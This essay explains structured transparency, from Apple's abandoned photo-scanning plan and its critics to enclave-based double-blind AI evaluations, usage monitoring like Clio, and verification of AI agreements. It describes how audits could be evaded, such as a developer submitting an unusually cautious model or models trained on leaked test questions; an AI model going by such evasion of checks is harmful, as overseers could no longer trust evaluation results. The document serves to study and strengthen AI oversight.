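Apple's August 2021 plan would have scanned photos on more than a billion devices for child sexual abuse images when people uploaded them to iCloud, the company's online storage service. According to Apple's security review (2021), the phone would compute a short fingerprint of each photo and compare it with encrypted fingerprints of known abuse images. The phone couldn't read the result. Apple's servers could decrypt information about the matching photos only after an account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. A human reviewer would then check low-resolution copies before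 Apple reported the account to a child safety organisation.

Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion. The system had produced three false matches in a test on 100 million photos that were not abuse images, but Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, when it chose the threshold of 30 matches. The claim is plausible for accidental errors, because at that assumed rate, if errors are independent, an account would need more than 5 million photos before the chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

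That reliability wouldn't carry over to a catastrophe detector. Apple was looking for collections of images that child safety organisations already had on file, so it could wait for 30 matches. Someone planning an attack may leave only one trace, and it may not resemble anything on file.

To address the problem of control, Apple planned to use only fingerprints that child safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had supplied, and to send the same database to every user worldwide. Users could check that the copy on their phone was the official one, and outside auditors could confirm how Apple had built it.

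Abelson and 13 other security researchers were not convinced. Within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code being published, people had created innocent images that falsely matched. Apple had planned for this with a second, secret fingerprint and human review. The more serious objection was that the limits depended on Apple's willingness to keep them. Apple could lower the threshold or add other kinds of image, and two governments could collude to supply the same fingerprints. The researchers ask what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus. They also point out that Apple had already given in to government pressure, for example by removing an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

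Apple's safeguards would have made a secret change difficult, though Abelson and colleagues doubt that outsiders can properly verify what a phone's operating system does. The safeguards would have given much less protection against a change that a government ordered openly.

Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". Its later explanation, summarised in IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), largely matched the critics' objections. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, said scanning could create new openings for data thieves, lead to "bulk surveillance", and encourage demands to search other kinds of content.

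Later events in Britain support the worry about government pressure. Apple introduced an option to encrypt iCloud data so that even Apple can't read it, and the British government ordered the company to disable it. According to Monteiro, Apple withdrew the option in Britain and challenged the order, and the government tried unsuccessfully to keep the challenge secret. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported that a judge in the United States dismissed a lawsuit over abuse material on iCloud in July 2026 and said that lawmakers should be responsible for protecting children. If lawmakers act, companies may not be free to decide whether to scan.

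### Objections that better cryptography wouldn't answer

Opponents of government access to encrypted data usually argue that criminals could use any access built for the police. Monteiro thinks this argument is sound but incomplete, because it would no longer apply if cryptographers built access that criminals couldn't use. Even then, the government would have imposed a structure for surveillance on everyone, including people under no suspicion. Monteiro quotes the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, who calls encryption "a tool for shifting power", which suggests that a purely technical assessment misses encryption's effect on power. Monteiro finds a similar concern in *Bugs in our Pockets*, which describes scanning everyone's private data without warrant or suspicion as crossing "a red line". That objection would apply even if nobody ever hacked the scanner. Monteiro acknowledges not offering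 an alternative theory of privacy.

The best reply comes from Segal and colleagues, who argue that agencies will conduct surveillance anyway, so researchers should make it accountable. Splitting keys among independent bodies and publishing the rules does limit power, because others can then refuse. The argument is strong in the bank-robbery case, where the FBI already had access to the records, but weaker for a system that would give governments information they can't currently get.

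Bambauer worries instead that well-filtered searches would detect too much crime. Such searches can improve both privacy and crime detection, Bambauer argues, and banning them would be irresponsible. But American law makes many minor acts criminal, punishes them harshly, and lets police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. People are safe from this largely because the police miss most offences. With near-perfect detection, officials could find grounds to imprison almost anyone. Bambauer therefore wants courts to limit arrest and imprisonment to seriously harmful conduct and to require even-handed searches.

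A detector restricted to threats of mass destruction would satisfy the first of those limits. It might not stay restricted for long, because a government that had paid for it would be tempted to use it against ordinary crime too, and Bostrom expects savings from that use.

Other critics reject Bostrom's starting point. They argue that few people want to destroy civilization, fewer have the skill, and controls on dangerous materials may be enough to stop them. Nielsen uses "Friendly World Hypothesis" for the view that catastrophe is extremely unlikely even without stronger policing or global governance. He held this view for most of his life but now has doubts, because the discoveries of the past century revealed dangers that would have seemed absurd beforehand. For example, two lumps of metal small enough for a person to carry can destroy a city if they are brought together quickly. That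 history makes the vulnerable world hypothesis hard to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the next such weapon will be easy to make, or that surveillance would be the best defence.

### Acting on an alarm

Even a perfect detector can't stop an attack by itself. Drexler's design ends with information reaching decision-makers "for potential action". Bostrom's preventive policing also includes interception, so someone must be able to reach a suspect in time and use force if necessary. If an attack takes months to prepare, police can seek a warrant and a court can review the evidence. But if it takes an afternoon, police may have to break down a suspect's door based only on the alarm, and most of the 100,000 people flagged in the example above would be innocent.

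Privacy tools don't give a government the power to act on a threat or prevent it from abusing that power. Even if cryptography stops an officer from reading a dissident's messages without approval, the officer can still arrest the dissident without consulting the system. Cryptography also can't help if a plotter lives in a country whose government refuses to act.

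## What has AI governance done with the idea?

An AI model raises many of the same problems as a patient's record. If a company gives outsiders a copy to test, it loses control of that copy. If it gives them nothing, they have to take its word for what the model can do. Bluemke and colleagues therefore carried structured transparency over to AI in 2023 and named several uses for it:

- Outside researchers could study a model without getting a copy.
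- Users could check that the model answering them is one that passed an audit.
- The developer of a therapy chatbot could monitor the quality of its answers without reading anyone's conversations.
- Groups that pool their data or money to build a model could control it jointly.
- Many independent evaluators could test models against their own standards and publish the results.

Bluemke and colleagues treat these uses as one system because each depends on the others. A company that builds an education app on someone else's model needs to know that the model is suitable for children. An evaluator has to test the model, a registry has to record the result, and the company has to be able to check that its app uses the version in the registry. If different firms build incompatible software for these steps, the company can't trace its app's model back to the test result. Bluemke and colleagues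 want open standards like those of the internet, partly so that no single firm ends up owning the tools used to oversee AI. The main trials so far have all used PySyft, a program from OpenMined, but it is free and open source, which reduces that risk.

### An audit with secrets on both sides

Suppose a government institute has 500 unpublished questions that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The institute won't show them to the developer, because the questions themselves may be dangerous and the developer might train on them, even by accident. The developer won't hand over the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model.

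In practice, the evaluator usually compromises by sending its questions through the developer's ordinary interface and relying on the developer's promise not to keep them. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in AI evaluation, argues that current methods protect developers' secrets much better than evaluators'. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half of 31 models.

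A secure enclave lets both sides keep their secrets. Each can first share a mock version of its model or questions, so that the other can write code to fit. They then exchange and approve the real code. The enclave sends both sides a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and each side checks that it matches what they agreed to. After this check, they upload the weights and the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

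The code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These are basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave. The institute can then accept code it can't fully read.

The five components of the framework translate into the following guarantees.

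| Component | What the audit must guarantee |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | The developer never sees the questions, and the institute never sees the weights |
| Output privacy | Neither side can work out the other's secrets from the result |
| Input verification | The weights belong to the model that the developer claims to be submitting |
| Output verification | The score comes from the agreed test, and customers later get answers from the same model |
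| Flow governance | Neither side can change the test or run a new one alone |

It is hard to prove that the tested model is the one in use. The enclave's signed report identifies its software, but the developer uploads the weights afterwards and could submit an unusually cautious version. To prevent this, the enclave could compute a fingerprint of the weights and publish it with the score. The servers that answer customers would then have to prove that their weights have the same fingerprint. Bluemke and colleagues propose a trusted registry of audited models for this purpose.

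Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a swap would be easy to detect, but every small update would need a new entry. That is one reason Bluemke and colleagues want audits to be quick to repeat. A fingerprint of the weights would also not detect changes to the instructions and safety filters around the model, which can greatly affect its behaviour. This kind of check is still mostly a proposal. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) lists protection against swapped models among the features that future systems could include.

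### Two platforms and four researchers

OpenMined's early work with social media companies used real data. In 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Governments and technology companies responded with the Christchurch Call, a commitment to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a project to help outsiders study the algorithms that recommend content. In a case study on the British government's website, OpenMined reports that the project's first phase ended in November 2023, after four external researchers studied data from LinkedIn and Dailymotion, a French video platform.

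The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and the platforms ran it on the real data without releasing that data. LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed during one session. According to OpenDP, which makes differential privacy software, LinkedIn required the researchers to use that technique and chose the privacy budget itself. Dailymotion provided data on 10 million recommendations. OpenMined says in its case study that differential privacy covered all results, but *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) says that Dailymotion's staff instead approved each query by hand.

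OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* concludes that LinkedIn distributes content more evenly than Dailymotion. The only figure it mentions there is 75 per cent, the share of recommendations that went to the top 10 per cent of videos under one Dailymotion algorithm. The share was 48 per cent under another Dailymotion algorithm, and 25 and 23 per cent under LinkedIn's two. The comparison is also rough because LinkedIn's data covered only the top post in each session.

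Beers and Toner add that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The platforms had let outsiders answer real questions about private data, but these findings are of little help in understanding radicalisation, the reason for the project. In 2025 the Paris Peace Forum still described a global research network as something the participants would like to build.

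### From stand-ins to a real model

In 2024 OpenMined tested the two-sided audit with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test as a small-scale pilot. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

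The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. About 96 per cent of that time went on writing and approving the evaluation, while moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds. Participants wanted something as simple as the padlock icon that web browsers use to mark a secure connection. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the evaluator, which would be a problem for a company with a secret design.

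The first trial with real secrets came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their prompts. One evaluator, AVERI, an institute that promotes independent AI audits, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Another, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

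The pilot shows that the companies and evaluators could agree on the arrangement. But the technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, gives no scores, so the public cannot learn from the pilot whether the model is safe.

Secrecy in the pilot was also weaker than in the design. Google did not rewrite the model's software to use only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. In principle, the enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company whose model was being tested, and its services also signed and verified the enclave's report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators therefore had to trust Google more.

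The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side. To do the same with a valuable Gemini model, Google would have to put the model's weights on a competitor's machines.

Scale is another difficulty. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model from 2025 that Google and OpenMined call "frontier class", on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors just to hold the weights. The enclave would then have to cover a cluster, and the timing of messages between processors might reveal something about the model. Speed is a smaller concern, since enclaves slow the processor by less than 5 per cent. *Double Blind Evals* identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

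### Studying how people use AI

Developers also want to know how people use their models, which may mean learning from conversations that users consider private. In December 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system for doing this. An AI model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, describes each group, and discards groups with too few users. Another automated check looks for any private information that remains. Anthropic's staff can then see, for example, that many people use the model to debug websites, without reading the conversations.

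Clio shares the aim of structured transparency, but relies on AI summaries and minimum group sizes rather than cryptography. It protects users mainly from curious employees, because the conversations remain readable on the company's servers. It also lacks the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, so users depend on the model to leave out the right details. In 2025 Daogao Liu, Edith Cohen and colleagues at Google proposed Urania, which provides this guarantee by adding noise. The noise makes rare uses harder to detect, and those may be the ones a safety team most wants to find.

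### Checking compliance with AI agreements

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would face a similar problem. Each would want proof that the others were complying, but none would want inspectors to copy its models. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights during training, while developers keep a record of how they trained it. Inspectors could then repeat short parts of the training to check the record.

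Shavit approached the problem by way of monitoring computing power rather than protecting data privacy. The two lines of work have since begun to overlap. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* lists Shavit's paper among works that show how to combine transparency with confidentiality. In July 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. One of Baker's co-authors, Miles Brundage, later worked on the Gemini pilot at AVERI.

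Using several independent methods matters more when checking a government than when auditing a company. A company's evaluator may reasonably doubt that a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would conspire against it, but a government can order companies in its territory to cooperate and can tamper with chips in its own data centres. Many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues describe did not yet exist, or no one had seriously tried to break them.

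The work was still at the research stage in 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties could produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or data centres. They considered methods ranging from zero-knowledge proofs to analog sensors.

### Control over training data

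OpenMined, one of Trask's two affiliations, has also applied the copy problem to AI training data. Once data owners supply data for training, they can't choose which answers it helps to produce. They must therefore either support every future use or withhold the data, and most withhold it. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* proposes "attribution-based control", which would let data owners decide which predictions to support and users choose which sources to rely on.

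Training blends sources together in a way that is hard to undo. The paper compares this to addition, where someone who sees only the number 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. It proposes keeping widely shared knowledge, such as grammar, in the model's weights, and keeping knowledge from particular sources in separate parts that their owners could switch on or off. OpenMined acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether models can be split this way. Privacy methods can also reduce accuracy. In one experiment on recognising handwritten digits, differential privacy cut it from 98.3 to 90 per cent.

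The potential gain is also uncertain. The paper estimates that a million times more data exists than developers use, but it puts the text people write each year at only about 3,500 times what the largest training sets contain.

### Is this enough access for an audit?

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see only its outputs, is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor with access to the weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, examine the model's internal activity, or retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how the developer built the model. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article about AVERI, says that independent auditors typically have access only to public interfaces.

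Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could get deeper access while the model stays on the developer's servers. *Position* objects that this would let the developer see the auditor's tests. An enclave could in principle meet both demands, because approved code could work directly on the weights without revealing them. But an auditor who notices something odd usually wants to try another test immediately, and in an enclave each new piece of code may need approval. An enclave also can't replace staff interviews or access to documents about training.

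Others may object that enclaves only move trust from the developer to the hardware. If the secret keys built into a chip leak, the guarantees fail. Outsiders also can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software. *Double Blind Evals* answers that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud provider can't alter it to target a particular evaluator. For evaluators, even an imperfect enclave is usually better than sending their questions to the developer in readable form. Developers take a bigger risk, since they normally keep their weights private and could not take back a stolen copy.

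### Who decides what to ask?

OpenMined criticises the usual interfaces for letting companies decide which audits to allow, but its own system has left them much of that power. Beers and Toner point out that model owners in the early trials could refuse any question. Even with the cryptography working perfectly, a developer could allow a test of whether its chatbot is rude and refuse a test of whether it helps hackers.

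OpenMined says in its case study that the Christchurch project showed that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two platforms and four researchers, especially as OpenMined says in the same document that the software was not yet ready for trials on private data without its help. Beers and Toner similarly conclude that companies can no longer use these concerns as conclusive excuses. They work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

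Beers and Toner suggest using legislation to limit the veto. They cite the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the US National Science Foundation had vetted. A similar rule for AI would let a public body decide which questions developers must answer, while privacy tools would limit what else the answers revealed.

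Even that would leave developers with influence over evaluators who hope to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for protecting evaluators' independence can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing current results. Hiding the test questions wouldn't help either, because the developer could still see whether the final report is favourable. Guaranteed access would help more, since the evaluator wouldn't need the developer's goodwill.

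Official support for these methods has so far been mostly voluntary. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed agencies to include secure enclaves in their plans, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The US standards agency NIST is now working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. ExecutiveGov identifies OpenMined's partner as NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The work will inform voluntary standards. Google's participation in the 2026 pilot was also voluntary, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says other leading companies have committed to giving outsiders access.
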